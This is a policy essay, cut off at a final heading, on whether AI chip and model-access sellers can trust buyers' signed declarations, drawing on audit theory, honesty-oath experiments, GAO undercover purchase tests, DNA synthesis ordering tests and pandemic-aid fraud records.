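A seller could avoid the problem by checking everybody, but would then bear the full cost of verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when the parties to a contract should pay to find out the truth. In his model, one person knows their own income and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income, because the informed person would report whatever figure made the payment smallest. Townsend found that the best contract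 of this kind fixes a standard payment and requires an audit only when income is low. This resembles an insurance policy with an excess, under which the insurer investigates only customers who make claims.

For access, this means a seller need not check an applicant who admits to being ineligible, which saves little because almost every applicant will claim to be eligible. Townsend's extension to random audits is more useful. In his example, auditing only some of the reports costs less than auditing all of them, and the threat of an audit still deters lying. The parties can reduce the chance of an audit, and so the cost, only until lying becomes worthwhile.

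For the established firm in the table, a perfect audit of one buyer in 25 would be enough on its own. If an audit costs $50,000, this policy costs an average of $2,000 per buyer. The policy depends on the declaration, which commits the buyer to a specific claim before it knows whether it will be audited. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. If real audits detected lies only half the time, the seller would have to audit about one buyer in 13.

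Random audits do not deter the front company. An audit after delivery can cost the company no more than $40,000. An audit before delivery can stop the sale, but the owner then loses only the cost of setting up the company. If that cost is $100,000 and success is worth $3 million, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is at least about 97 per cent. The seller therefore has to check practically every large order from an unknown buyer, to block ineligible buyers who will keep trying.

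### A thousand applicants

Another invented example shows how a declaration and a check work together. A seller has 1,000 applicants, 20 of them ineligible. A declaration with penalties deters half of the ineligible applicants and none of the eligible ones. A check then stops 90% of the remaining ineligible applicants, but also wrongly rejects 1% of eligible buyers.

| Policy | Eligible buyers admitted | Ineligible buyers admitted | Ineligible share of accounts |
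|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Declaration only | 980 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Check only | About 970 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Declaration, then check | About 970 | 1 | 0.1% |

The declaration keeps out ten ineligible buyers when there is no check, but only one more when it is added to the check. It may still be worth having, because it takes almost no effort, while the check burdens honest buyers. The check rejects nine ineligible applicants and about ten eligible ones, so slightly more than half of its rejections are mistakes. This happens because eligible applicants far outnumber ineligible ones, and the seller therefore needs a quick way to hear appeals.

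The final figure of 0.1 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the declaration will have deterred the ineligible buyers with the most to lose, such as established firms, and left the front companies, which prepare their paperwork carefully. If the check stopped only half of the remaining ten, five would get in and the ineligible share would be about 0.5 per cent.

The share of accounts held by ineligible buyers can also be a poor measure of the harm. Suppose the 970 eligible buyers order 16 chips each, or 15,520 in total, and the one ineligible buyer who gets through orders 4,000. That buyer has 0.1 per cent of the accounts but about a fifth of the chips. If the nine ineligible applicants who failed the check wanted 16 chips each, the check stopped 90 per cent of the ineligible applicants but only about 3.5 per cent of the chips that the ten ineligible applicants wanted.

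This is a reason to check large orders more thoroughly, but a hidden buyer can split an order for 4,000 chips among forty companies, so a seller also has to look for connections between small customers. With hosted models, the harm may have little to do with the size of the account, since a few answers about a serious software vulnerability could matter more than a year of heavy but harmless use.

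### The seller's interest in a convenient form

So far the seller has been trying to keep ineligible buyers out, but it also makes money by selling to them. Suppose the manufacturer earns $1.5 million on the server order and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the buyer is ineligible. A thorough check costs $50,000, and the manufacturer loses its profit if the check shows that the buyer is ineligible. That adds an expected loss of $75,000, bringing the total expected cost of the check to $125,000.

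If there is a 5 per cent chance that the buyer is ineligible, and a 20 per cent chance that the authorities would discover a sale to an ineligible buyer, a manufacturer that skips the check risks a penalty in 1 per cent of sales. Without a signed form, the penalty might be $30 million, so the expected loss is $300,000 and the check is worthwhile. If a clean-looking form reduces the likely penalty to $2 million, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and the manufacturer does better to accept the form and ask nothing more. The form then makes verification less likely, even though its wording is sound.

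The manufacturer has assets and control over the shipment, the features that in Shavell's analysis make it useful to extend liability beyond the wrongdoer. That liability could be strict, so that a party pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was, or it could follow a negligence rule, under which a party that took proper care pays nothing. Shavell found that the negligence rule can induce proper care even in a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause, because taking care removes the liability entirely.

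A small chip reseller may be such a party. A rule that protects it if it completes a defined set of checks could therefore work better than a huge fine for every bad sale, provided the checks are demanding. If collecting a signature counts as "proper care", resellers will do only that.

### Buyers with a government behind them

A front company working for a state may be able to pay the fine, but it will still lie if the government values the chips highly enough and reimburses it. Suppose a military programme would gain $100 million from the $15 million server order, after paying for the servers. A 20 per cent chance of a $30 million fine adds an expected $6 million to the cost. Even if the fine were certain, the programme would still gain $70 million.

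A denial order or the threat of prison would do little to deter such a buyer or the owner in Shenzhen. A declaration can help a seller against these buyers only if the seller checks a claim in it before delivery or can withdraw the buyer's access.

### The best case for relying on a declaration

A penalty for lying is most likely to keep declarations honest when the buyer is a known company, has assets in a country whose courts will enforce a judgment, and expects to keep buying. Spence observed that people who return to a market often have a reason to report accurately now so that others will believe them later. He built his model for job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to earn such a reputation. A pharmaceutical company that rents computing power every month is much better placed to earn one. If the arrangement is worth $1 million a quarter to the company, five more years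 are worth $20 million before discounting, and the company would risk all of that by lending its account to a banned customer.

This protection weakens when the buyer expects the relationship to end. A company that is about to close, or that thinks a new rule will soon exclude it, has less future business to lose. A seller therefore has reason to look again at a sudden large order from a long-standing customer.

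Access that the provider can withdraw also helps, because a liar who loses it early loses much of the gain. Suppose an ineligible buyer would gain $3 million from a year of rented computing, spread evenly over the months, and the provider has a 90 per cent chance of discovering the lie at the end of the first month. The expected gain is $525,000, so a forfeitable deposit of $600,000 would deter the lie. If the buyer instead received servers worth $3 million and kept them after detection, the deposit would have to be more than $3.3 million. The smaller deposit depends on monitoring that catches nine in ten liars within a month.

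If a buyer meets all these conditions and the seller has verified its identity, a specific declaration with occasional audits could reasonably replace a full investigation of the buyer's ownership and plans.

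## Experiments on honesty declarations and test purchases

In the example of the thousand applicants, the declaration deterred half of the ineligible buyers and the seller's check stopped nine in ten of the rest. Both figures are guesses. Researchers have tested a similar kind of deterrence by asking people to promise honesty before giving them a chance to cheat for money, and undercover investigators have tested similar checks by giving sellers false papers and seeing which of them shipped.

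### Does a promise of honesty reduce lying?

The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants played a tax game for real money and could keep more of it by evading tax. One group took no oath. Each of the other 21 groups took a different honesty oath from a set that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. The groups averaged just under a thousand people each.

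Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no statistically clear difference. The wording therefore matters, but Zickfeld and colleagues found that neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. Lawyers who draft a seller's certification must also guess which wording will work, usually without testing it.

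The best oath offers only tentative support for the guess that a declaration deters half of the people who would otherwise lie. The best of 21 results usually owes something to luck, so the same oath would probably do somewhat worse in a second test. Tax evasion is also a matter of degree, whereas a buyer that declares it has no Chinese parent company has either told the truth or lied. If everyone who was hiding half of their income hid a quarter instead, evasion would halve without anyone becoming honest.

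In an earlier and more famous study, published in *PNAS* in 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a tax or insurance form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their field evidence came from odometer readings reported by a car insurer's customers, who had a reason to understate them because higher mileage usually costs more to insure. According to Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top reported 2,427.8 more miles per car, a difference of 10.25 per cent. The finding was attractive because moving a signature line costs nothing, and various government agencies adopted the practice.

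Later experiments, run by a team that included all five original authors, did not replicate the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five conceptual replications, which tested the same idea with different materials on 4,559 people, followed by a direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments on 1,235 people. None of the six found an effect. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), a note by one of the original authors.

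These failed replications mainly compared signature positions, whereas Zickfeld and colleagues compared an oath with no oath, so both sets of results can be right. Moving the signature line probably won't help a seller, but the content of the statement may. Mazar and Ariely co-wrote both the retracted paper and the oath study, which has thirty authors.

These findings may not apply much to an organised buyer. A participant in the tax game decides alone and on the spot whether to cheat for a small sum. By contrast, the owner in Shenzhen decided to lie before the Malaysian company existed, and somebody else signs the form. The experiments are a better guide to the hobbyist who is tempted to pose as a security professional.

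The experimental results may also apply to the people a front company has to hire. A nominee director or an office manager may not have thought about what they are helping to conceal, and a specific statement about Chinese ownership could make them hesitate when a general promise to obey the law would not. That seems plausible, but a tax game with individual players doesn't test it.

### Military and dual-use goods, 2009

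Unlike experiments on honesty declarations, undercover purchases measure only whether the seller notices a lie, because the investigators have already decided to tell one. They cannot show how many real buyers the certification form would have deterred, because government investigators do not risk prison by signing it falsely.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, carried out such a test between May 2008 and June 2009. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators used a bogus company and fictitious identities to seek twelve kinds of sensitive goods from American manufacturers and distributors. Seven were dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and five were military. The investigators bought ten and borrowed one. For the twelfth, an oscilloscope costing over $7,500, they stopped after getting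 a price quote, and the distributor confirmed it would have sold the item without any verification.

| Item | What the seller asked for | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap, a switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon | A form giving the buyer's name and intended use | Whether the buyer and its company existed |
| Accelerometer, suitable for "smart" bombs | A certificate promising research use and no export | Whether any of it was true |
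| Gyro chip, used in guided missiles | An end-user agreement | Whether the company was real |
| Two amplifiers for radar and satellite links | An end-user agreement promising no unlicensed export | Whether any of it was true |
| F-16 engine computer | An end-user agreement and a driving licence | Positive evidence that the buyer existed |
| Night-vision monocular | A dealer agreement | Whether the dealer was a real business |
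| Tactical vest | Military identification | Whether the identification was genuine |
| Infra-red flags that identify friendly soldiers | A name, a card and an address | The military identification that the seller's own policy required |
| Two encrypted radios, on loan | A driving licence | Whether the borrower was a real dealer |
| Line receivers and an inclinometer, both usable in roadside bombs | No statement of use | Identity and use |

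In five of the ten purchases, the investigators filled in a statement of how they would use the goods, and the seller accepted it each time. Kutz does not say how many sellers refused, so the test shows that false declarations can work but not how often they do.

The sellers broke no law. A company selling these goods within the United States had no duty to investigate the buyer, although it could be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the buyer meant to export them. Some did more than the law required. The gyro chip's manufacturer trained its staff in export rules, hired consultants and warned the buyer about the export restrictions. The inclinometer's manufacturer said it had seen none of the warning signs on the Commerce Department's list, and Kutz agreed.

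The seller of the F-16 computer, who ran a one-man business in Georgia, made the most serious attempt to check the buyer. He told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2009 that he had obtained an end-use certificate and a copy of the buyer's identification, looked at satellite images of both addresses, searched public information on the company and asked a police contact whether the buyer was wanted. He also deliberately drew out the sale because he thought a criminal would become nervous and withdraw, but the investigators waited, and he shipped the computer more than four months after the first contact.

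His checks looked mainly for signs that something was wrong, such as a criminal record, which a fictitious buyer would not have. Kutz told the same hearing that he did not know how anyone could do a background check on a person who does not exist. To catch a fictitious buyer, a seller needs a reliable source that would have a record of any real buyer. The Georgia seller asked Congress for access to a system like the one firearms dealers use, in which a government agency checks the buyer's details.

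At the hearing, Kutz read out part of a certificate his team had signed, which promised that an amplifier would not be used in nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He said that such a document "doesn't really prevent anything", but that law enforcement had used end-use statements in criminal cases to show knowledge and intent. This supports requiring a signature for its value as evidence, at least where investigators can find the person who signed.

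A right to audit can make a declaration more useful if the seller uses it. ITT Night Vision, one of two larger manufacturers that gave testimony, required its dealers to sign end-use agreements and reserved the right to audit them. A vice-president testified that the company had not yet carried out an audit because of limited resources. A dealer who knows this has no more reason to be honest than it would without the audit clause.

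PerkinElmer, which made spark gaps, did not ask domestic buyers for an end-use statement, but it had once caught a false statement of purpose. In 2003 it received a request for 200 spark gaps, supposedly for medical use abroad. Its staff compared the stated purpose with the order and noticed that the quantity did not fit medical use in that part of the world. The export paperwork was also incomplete. The company told the Commerce Department and helped with a sting operation, which traced the goods to Pakistan. The man who had arranged the purchase was sentenced to three years in prison.

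With the help of foreign officials, the investigators also mailed dummy versions of several items, including the gyro chip and the accelerometer, to a country known as a transit point for illegal exports. US customs did not inspect the boxes. Enforcement officials said they could not search every package leaving the country, and Kutz concluded that such exports should be stopped at the original sale. Once a seller had shipped these goods, there was little to enforce the buyer's promise not to export them.

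### Radioactive material, 2022

The next test involved a licence, which should be stronger evidence than a buyer's own statement because a government body issues it. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes attempts to buy radioactive material with forged licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material, sorts such material into five categories by quantity, with category 1 the most dangerous. The investigators sought category 3 quantities, which can cause permanent injury. GAO thinks these quantities could do billions of dollars of damage in a dirty bomb, which uses a conventional explosive to scatter radioactive material.

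According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO set up five shell companies in four states. Two American vendors accepted copies of a forged licence, took payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material never left the control of the vendors and carriers.

A third purchase failed. A foreign vendor was ready to sell but first asked the state regulator whether the licence was genuine. The regulator saw that it was not and called the FBI. GAO points out that US rules did not require the vendor to check and that doing so was against its financial interest.

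Three purchases are too few to estimate a success rate, and GAO had also approached other foreign vendors without reaching the point of sale. But the three vendors can be compared directly because all of them received a forged licence, and the forgery failed only with the one that contacted the supposed issuer. The two that shipped had not necessarily broken any rule, since the regulations let vendors choose among several verification methods for category 3, including obtaining a copy of the licence.

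For categories 1 and 2, vendors must confirm the licence with the regulator or through an official verification system. The investigators did not try to buy those quantities, but GAO warned that a buyer might accumulate a category 2 quantity from several category 3 purchases without facing the stricter check. A chip buyer could split an order in the same way.

GAO had found similar problems before. In 2007, its investigators obtained a genuine licence through a shell company, altered it and secured commitments to buy a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. For *Nuclear Security*, published in 2016, they tested the licensing bodies by applying in the names of three fictitious companies. Regulators rejected two of the applications and granted the third. The investigators had not tried to make the site look like a working business, but in the third case, the trade publication Exchange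 Monitor reports, the official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining key aspects of the company. The licence itself therefore relied on self-certification. The investigators then altered it and again secured commitments to buy.

After the 2022 test, GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to verify category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC agreed that vendors should do so but would not issue an emergency order, because its officials did not think the consequences of a category 3 dirty bomb were serious enough. They disagree because the NRC considers only prompt deaths and the immediate health effects of radiation, while GAO also counts the cost of cleaning up and the deaths that an evacuation could cause.

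The NRC chose the slower route of drafting a new rule. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, so the draft did not pass. GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC also postponed work on licences that are harder to forge. It planned to resume testing features such as QR codes in late fiscal 2026 and finish in early 2027. Four years after the second undercover purchase, GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open.

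### Synthetic DNA, 2023

Companies that make DNA to order also have to decide whether to trust customers they do not know. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a false name, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped the fragments.

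Unlike GAO's 2009 investigation, this test provides a total from which to calculate a rate. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) reports that only one supplier recognised a possible hazard and asked for proof of safety approval. The delivery address also had no laboratory, which could have prompted questions.

Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members commit to screening both orders and customers. DC Journal reports that twelve of the thirteen shipped, which implies that 24 of the 25 non-members did too. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that a supplier's membership protected anyone.

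The 95 per cent figure reflects both failures to recognise the product and failures to question the buyer, so it is not the failure rate of identity checks. The researchers had disguised their orders, and the University of Nebraska's medical centre, UNMC, quotes their conclusion that nearly all screening in use in October 2023 failed to reject "lightly disguised orders". A supplier that did not recognise the sequence as dangerous had less reason to investigate the customer. The test does not show how many suppliers would have shipped if they had recognised the virus.

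A seller of AI chips knows exactly what it is selling, but the developer of a hosted model often does not know what it is providing, because a customer can split a dangerous request into parts that look harmless.

Esvelt stressed that the suppliers had acted legally. No law regulated DNA synthesis, and the consortium had asked Congress for regulation. He said its members did not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. The seller of the F-16 computer had made much the same complaint fifteen years earlier.

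*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a 2024 White House framework that, from April 2025, would have required institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders and checked that the customer behind any flagged order was legitimate. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have made suppliers look for dangerous sequences that a buyer had split into short pieces. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to extend screening to research without federal funding.

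Few people in this field defend voluntary screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concludes that two decades of promoting it have not made screening common or effective enough. The paper estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. If screening is not universal, the paper's approach relies on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, so that any order might expose them. This approach resembles Townsend's random audits and would work best against a buyer with something to lose.

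### Shell companies and the threat of penalties

A certificate of incorporation is among the first documents a seller would ask the Malaysian company for. How much it proves depends partly on who set up the company, which is often a specialist firm called a corporate service provider. International anti-money-laundering standards call for these firms to establish who their customers really are.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identity. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in more than 180 countries. They randomly varied the wording to compare how providers responded. Some emails suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist finance, some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and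 some offered extra money for confidentiality.

Many providers did not reply. In 48 per cent of the replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document. Providers in the traditional tax havens were more likely to follow the rules than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A seller may therefore be wrong to trust a company from Delaware more than one from the Cayman Islands.

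Mentioning the rules did not make providers more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. An offer of extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Providers replied less often to customers whose profile suggested terrorist finance, so they paid some attention to who was writing.

The result about penalties is relevant to declarations, many of which warn that false statements can lead to prison. But it concerns the seller's duty to check rather than the buyer's temptation to lie. The warning also came from a prospective customer, and a provider might take the same words more seriously from a regulator about to inspect its files. Still, the experiment suggests that reminding an intermediary of its legal duties changes little if it does not expect anyone to enforce them.

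The emailed replies also don't show whether a sale would have gone through. Some providers that asked for nothing at first might have required documents before registering the company, which would make the true failure rate lower. The cases where a provider didn't reply are ambiguous too, because it may have been suspicious or may have just ignored the email.

A 2021 US law later required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A front company formed there can again be a genuine legal entity without telling the federal government who owns it.

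### How far the results apply to AI

GAO's 2009 results probably overstate how easily a fictitious company could buy a large order of AI chips today. The military and dual-use goods GAO bought in 2008 and 2009 cost between $78 and $3,600 each. No seller would spend $50,000 investigating the buyer of a $735 spark gap, but it might well do so before shipping $15 million of servers. The sellers in GAO's test also had no duty to investigate a domestic buyer, whereas a server manufacturer now has BIS's 2025 guidance on checking new customers.

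The test purchases are a closer match for small purchases of computing power or AI access. A person who rents a few chips by the hour, or opens an account with a model developer, pays sums like those in the GAO test and may deal only with a web page. Unless the provider has automated its checks, it has the same reason as the spark-gap manufacturer to accept the form unchecked and make the sale.

A real front company is also harder to detect than GAO's. The investigators invented people and a business, so a good identity check would have exposed them. A seller could carry out every identity check missing from GAO's test and still ship to a genuine company that is buying for someone else. Comparing the order with its stated purpose, as PerkinElmer did, is more useful against such a buyer than checking identities more closely.

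The vendor that exposed the forged radiation licence could ask a regulator that knew for certain whether the licence was genuine. AI sellers often have no such source, though they can check some claims. BIS can confirm whether a buyer of restricted chips holds a BIS licence, and a university can confirm that a researcher works there, which would help a developer that restricts a model to certain professions. But no public body holds a complete record of who ultimately owns every company in Malaysia or Singapore, and none knows in advance who will use a buyer's servers over the internet.

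A test of AI sellers should therefore use more than one kind of false buyer. An invented company would show whether sellers verify identity, while a properly registered company with a concealed customer would show whether they also check whom the company is buying for. The testers would also need to record every refusal, which GAO did not do in 2009, and vary the size of the order, since sellers may carefully check an order for a thousand chips but approve one for sixteen with little scrutiny.

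## What happened where other fields relied on self-certification

Tests with undercover buyers cover a few dozen sellers, while governments have relied on signed statements from millions of people. Some of those governments later added checks, or already checked only certain claims. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, and in each one, factors other than the checks could explain part of the result.

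### Pandemic aid in the United States

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others outside ordinary unemployment insurance. For the first nine months, states paid applicants who certified their work history and stated that the pandemic had stopped them from working. According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, the law required states to accept this certification and did not require proof of earlier income. In ordinary unemployment insurance, a state can check a claim with the former employer, but many of these applicants had none.

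The Small Business Administration (SBA) also relied on self-certification in its pandemic lending. Its Paycheck Protection Program offered forgivable loans through private lenders, and its disaster loan programme paid businesses directly. According to SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), a law prevented the agency from checking applications against tax records in 2020. The agency also failed to use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that compares applicants with federal databases. More than 57,000 loans worth $3.6 billion went to recipients listed in that system.

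The penalties for lying were severe. The Paycheck Protection form listed a penalty of up to 30 years in prison for a false statement to a federally insured lender. Some people went to prison, including one who was sentenced to 75 months for using other people's Social Security numbers to file about 250 unemployment claims.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total paid. The estimate covers all the unemployment programmes, but GAO found higher fraud rates in the self-certified programme than in the others. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to its sampling, but did not dispute that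 fraud was rampant early on.

The estimates for business loans differ much more. The SBA's inspector general put potentially fraudulent loans at over $200 billion and repeated that figure in March 2025 (Coleman, 2025, *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud*). The SBA itself expects to find about $36 billion of likely fraud across its four relief programmes. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because the SBA counts only what still looked fraudulent after its staff reviewed it. Its automated screening had flagged over $400 billion as suspicious, and staff cleared most of the flags. Neither estimate is an amount proved in court.

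To test its fraud estimate, the SBA checked who was repaying the disaster loans, assuming that people who had used stolen identities would not. It projected that 85.6 per cent of the portfolio would make at least one payment and that another 8.1 per cent would fail to pay for honest reasons, such as closure. The remaining 6.3 per cent, about $24 billion, was close to the $28 billion it had already referred as likely fraud. The method works for invented businesses, but a real business that exaggerated its revenue to get a larger loan might well repay it and be counted as honest.

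From 2021 the SBA screened applications before paying, comparing disaster loan applications with tax transcripts, using Do Not Pay and having staff review suspicious cases. By its own count, 86 per cent of the likely fraud dates from the first nine months of the pandemic. More money also went out in that period, so the share alone exaggerates the change. The agency paid about $742 billion in the first wave and $455 billion in the second, which implies a fraud rate of roughly 4.2 per cent before the new checks and 1.1 per cent after them.

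Two programmes that began in 2021 had these checks from the start. The SBA referred 0.75 per cent of the money in its restaurant fund as likely fraud, and 0.33 per cent in its grants for theatres and other venues. The main confounder is the change in applicants. The venue programme had only 13,000 recipients, in a trade where it is fairly easy to see whether a business exists, while the disaster programme made more than ten million loans and advances to businesses of every kind. In its report, the SBA credits its own leadership with the improvement, so it is not a disinterested source.

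The lenders' role complicates the comparison further. The SBA estimates that likely fraud made up under 1 per cent of the $792 billion in Paycheck Protection loans, most of which also dated from 2020, and about 7 per cent of the disaster money. It notes that private lenders could turn away suspicious applicants before the SBA saw them. Many lenders already knew their borrowers, which may have done more to prevent fraud than the certification did. Others collected their fees and ignored signs of fraud, and the SBA recommends changing the rules that protected lenders from liability so that they share the cost of fraud.

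States tightened the unemployment programme gradually. In April 2020, 35 per cent of the states GAO surveyed were verifying government-issued identification. The share had risen to 77 per cent by December, when Congress began to require proof of past work and procedures for checking identity, and it peaked at 85 per cent the following spring. Officials in one state told GAO that extra identity checks had helped end a surge in the theft of genuine claimants' benefits. Their account is useful, but GAO did not measure the fraud rate before and after each state's change, and the states made other changes in the same months.

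GAO's case files also show how a check can fail. One state verified an applicant's identity in February 2021, although the applicant's own papers showed work in another state and lower earnings than the application claimed. The state paid over $13,000 before stopping. Another accepted a wage statement that had several fonts and someone else's Social Security number. A third began verifying identities in August 2020 but exempted people it had already approved, and kept paying a suspicious claim from July for 65 weeks. A seller of computing power that applies stricter checks only to new customers would make the same mistake.

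The government could have detected much of the fraud with records it already held. PRAC, the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, sent the Social Security Administration a random sample of 662,000 identity records from funded applications and had answers in less than a week. Nearly 24,000 records had a Social Security number that had never been issued or did not match the applicant's name or date of birth. From this sample, PRAC's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (June 2025) estimated that the programmes had paid $79 billion to applicants using over 1.4 million stolen or invalid numbers.

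Some of those mismatches had innocent causes, such as a nickname or a first and last name in the wrong order, but PRAC could not say how many. It also thinks the check missed some fraud, because the Paycheck Protection form did not ask for a date of birth and 87 per cent of the sampled records from that programme lacked one. A declaration can help a later check only if it collects details that investigators can compare with other records.

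By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1 per cent of GAO's estimate of the fraud. The SBA expected to refer 744,000 paid loans and grants to its inspector general, while the two main loan programmes had produced 526 convictions. One person can be behind many loans, but convictions were still very few compared with the expected referrals. In many of the unemployment cases, the person named on the declaration was a victim who had never seen it.

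The *COVID 19 Pandemic Loan Fraud Staff Report*, from the Republican-led House Committee on Small Business, concluded that future programmes should avoid self-certification. The SBA under a Democratic president had earlier recommended preventing fraud before payment instead of pursuing it afterwards. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) reports that a Treasury official told lawmakers in January 2026 that all federal programmes were on track to make full use of Do Not Pay by the end of the fiscal year. The Treasury was still seeking the ability to query tax and Social Security numbers before each payment.

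### Firearm sales

Someone who buys a gun from a licensed US dealer signs Form 4473 to certify that they are not legally barred from owning one, for example by a felony conviction. The dealer then requests a background check, usually from the FBI, which searches criminal and other records. A false answer is punishable by up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to a 2018 article republished by FOAC, a gun owners' group.

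GAO found that the federal system handled 8,606,286 transactions in fiscal year 2017 and denied 112,090 of them, or 1.3 per cent. The federal firearms bureau referred about 12,700 denials to its field offices for investigation. By June 2018, federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases.

So about one denied buyer in 9,300 faced federal prosecution. If every denied buyer had lied and every prosecution had ended in the maximum sentence, the expected punishment for a lie would have been a little over nine hours in prison. Deliberate liars faced a higher risk than that, because some denied buyers had misunderstood the question or shared a name with a criminal, but the risk was still far too low to meet the deterrence condition for anyone who badly wanted a gun.

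Prosecutors mostly pursued these cases when there was something worse than a false answer on the form, according to an official report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Prosecutions for Lying on Gun Background Checks Fall to New Low*. The Justice Department preferred to pursue people who had actually obtained guns illegally, and some of the bureau's field offices sent warning notices instead. This is a sensible use of limited time, since a denied buyer leaves the shop without a gun, but it makes the penalties printed on the form much less of a threat.

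The denials show that the database caught many people whom the signature had not deterred. The system is hard to judge mainly because the figures leave out felons who read the form and decided not to buy, and do not show how many denied buyers later got a gun elsewhere. Federal law does not require private sellers to run a check.

The database also cannot detect when a person with a clean record buys a gun for somebody who would fail the check, and a chip seller would face a similar problem. Signers of Form 4473 must therefore state whether they are the actual buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had answered yes while buying a pistol for his uncle. A criminal records check could not have exposed that lie, because he had given his real identity.

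### Private investments

US companies can raise money privately without registering the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually by selling to "accredited investors". Individuals qualify mainly by earning more than $200,000 in each of the past two years or by having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The law presumes that such people can look after themselves or bear a loss.

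Two versions of the exemption treat investors' claims about their own status differently. Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise, and companies have long normally let investors certify their own status. Rule 506(c), in force since 2013, allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. Companies have often done so by checking tax forms or bank statements, or by getting a letter from the investor's lawyer or accountant.

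Rule 506(c), the version that required checks, was "lightly used" because of the administrative burden, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC No‑Action Letter Concerning General Solicitations Under Rule 506(c) Opens the Door*. Investors dislike handing over their financial records, and companies could raise money from people they already knew without asking for those records. AI sellers could likewise avoid a verification rule if it applied to only one route to the same product.

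On 12 March 2025, SEC staff accepted an easier way to verify that investors are accredited, in a letter to the law firm Latham & Watkins. According to Cahill's *SEC Staff Issues No Action Letter Addressing Accredited Investor Status Verification* (2025), the company sets a minimum investment of $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for a legal entity, and the investor states in writing that they are accredited and that nobody else is financing the minimum investment. Dechert adds that the company must not actually know these statements to be false. Vedder Price's *SEC Staff No-Action Letter Allows Issuers to Rely on High Minimum Investment* says that in practice the letter lets companies rely on self-certification in some circumstances.

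The large payment makes the signature more believable, much as education separates workers in Spence's model. Someone who can put $200,000 into one risky venture probably has other money, and a person of modest means would struggle to find that much. The statement about financing is meant to rule out borrowed money, but the company has only the investor's word for that too.

An investor who lies faces little punishment. The company could sue over a false representation, but it has little reason to once it has the money it wanted. The company faces the greater legal risk, because if it sold to ineligible investors it can lose the exemption and have to refund its investors. The relative popularity of the two rules is evidence of the burden of checking, but it doesn't show how often investors make false claims, because those normally come to light only when an investment fails and somebody sues.

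Investor accreditation is also a weaker comparison for AI than it looks, because the rules exist largely to protect the investor. People who exaggerate their wealth to get into a bad investment mainly hurt themselves, and that risk deters some of them from lying. A front company that lies to obtain chips lacks this deterrent because the harm falls on others.

A high minimum order would not help a chip seller either. A large investment is evidence of wealth, which is what the investor has to prove. A $15 million payment for servers proves only that somebody has $15 million, so it can't rule out a hidden owner in Shenzhen who has the money.

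### The UK register of company owners

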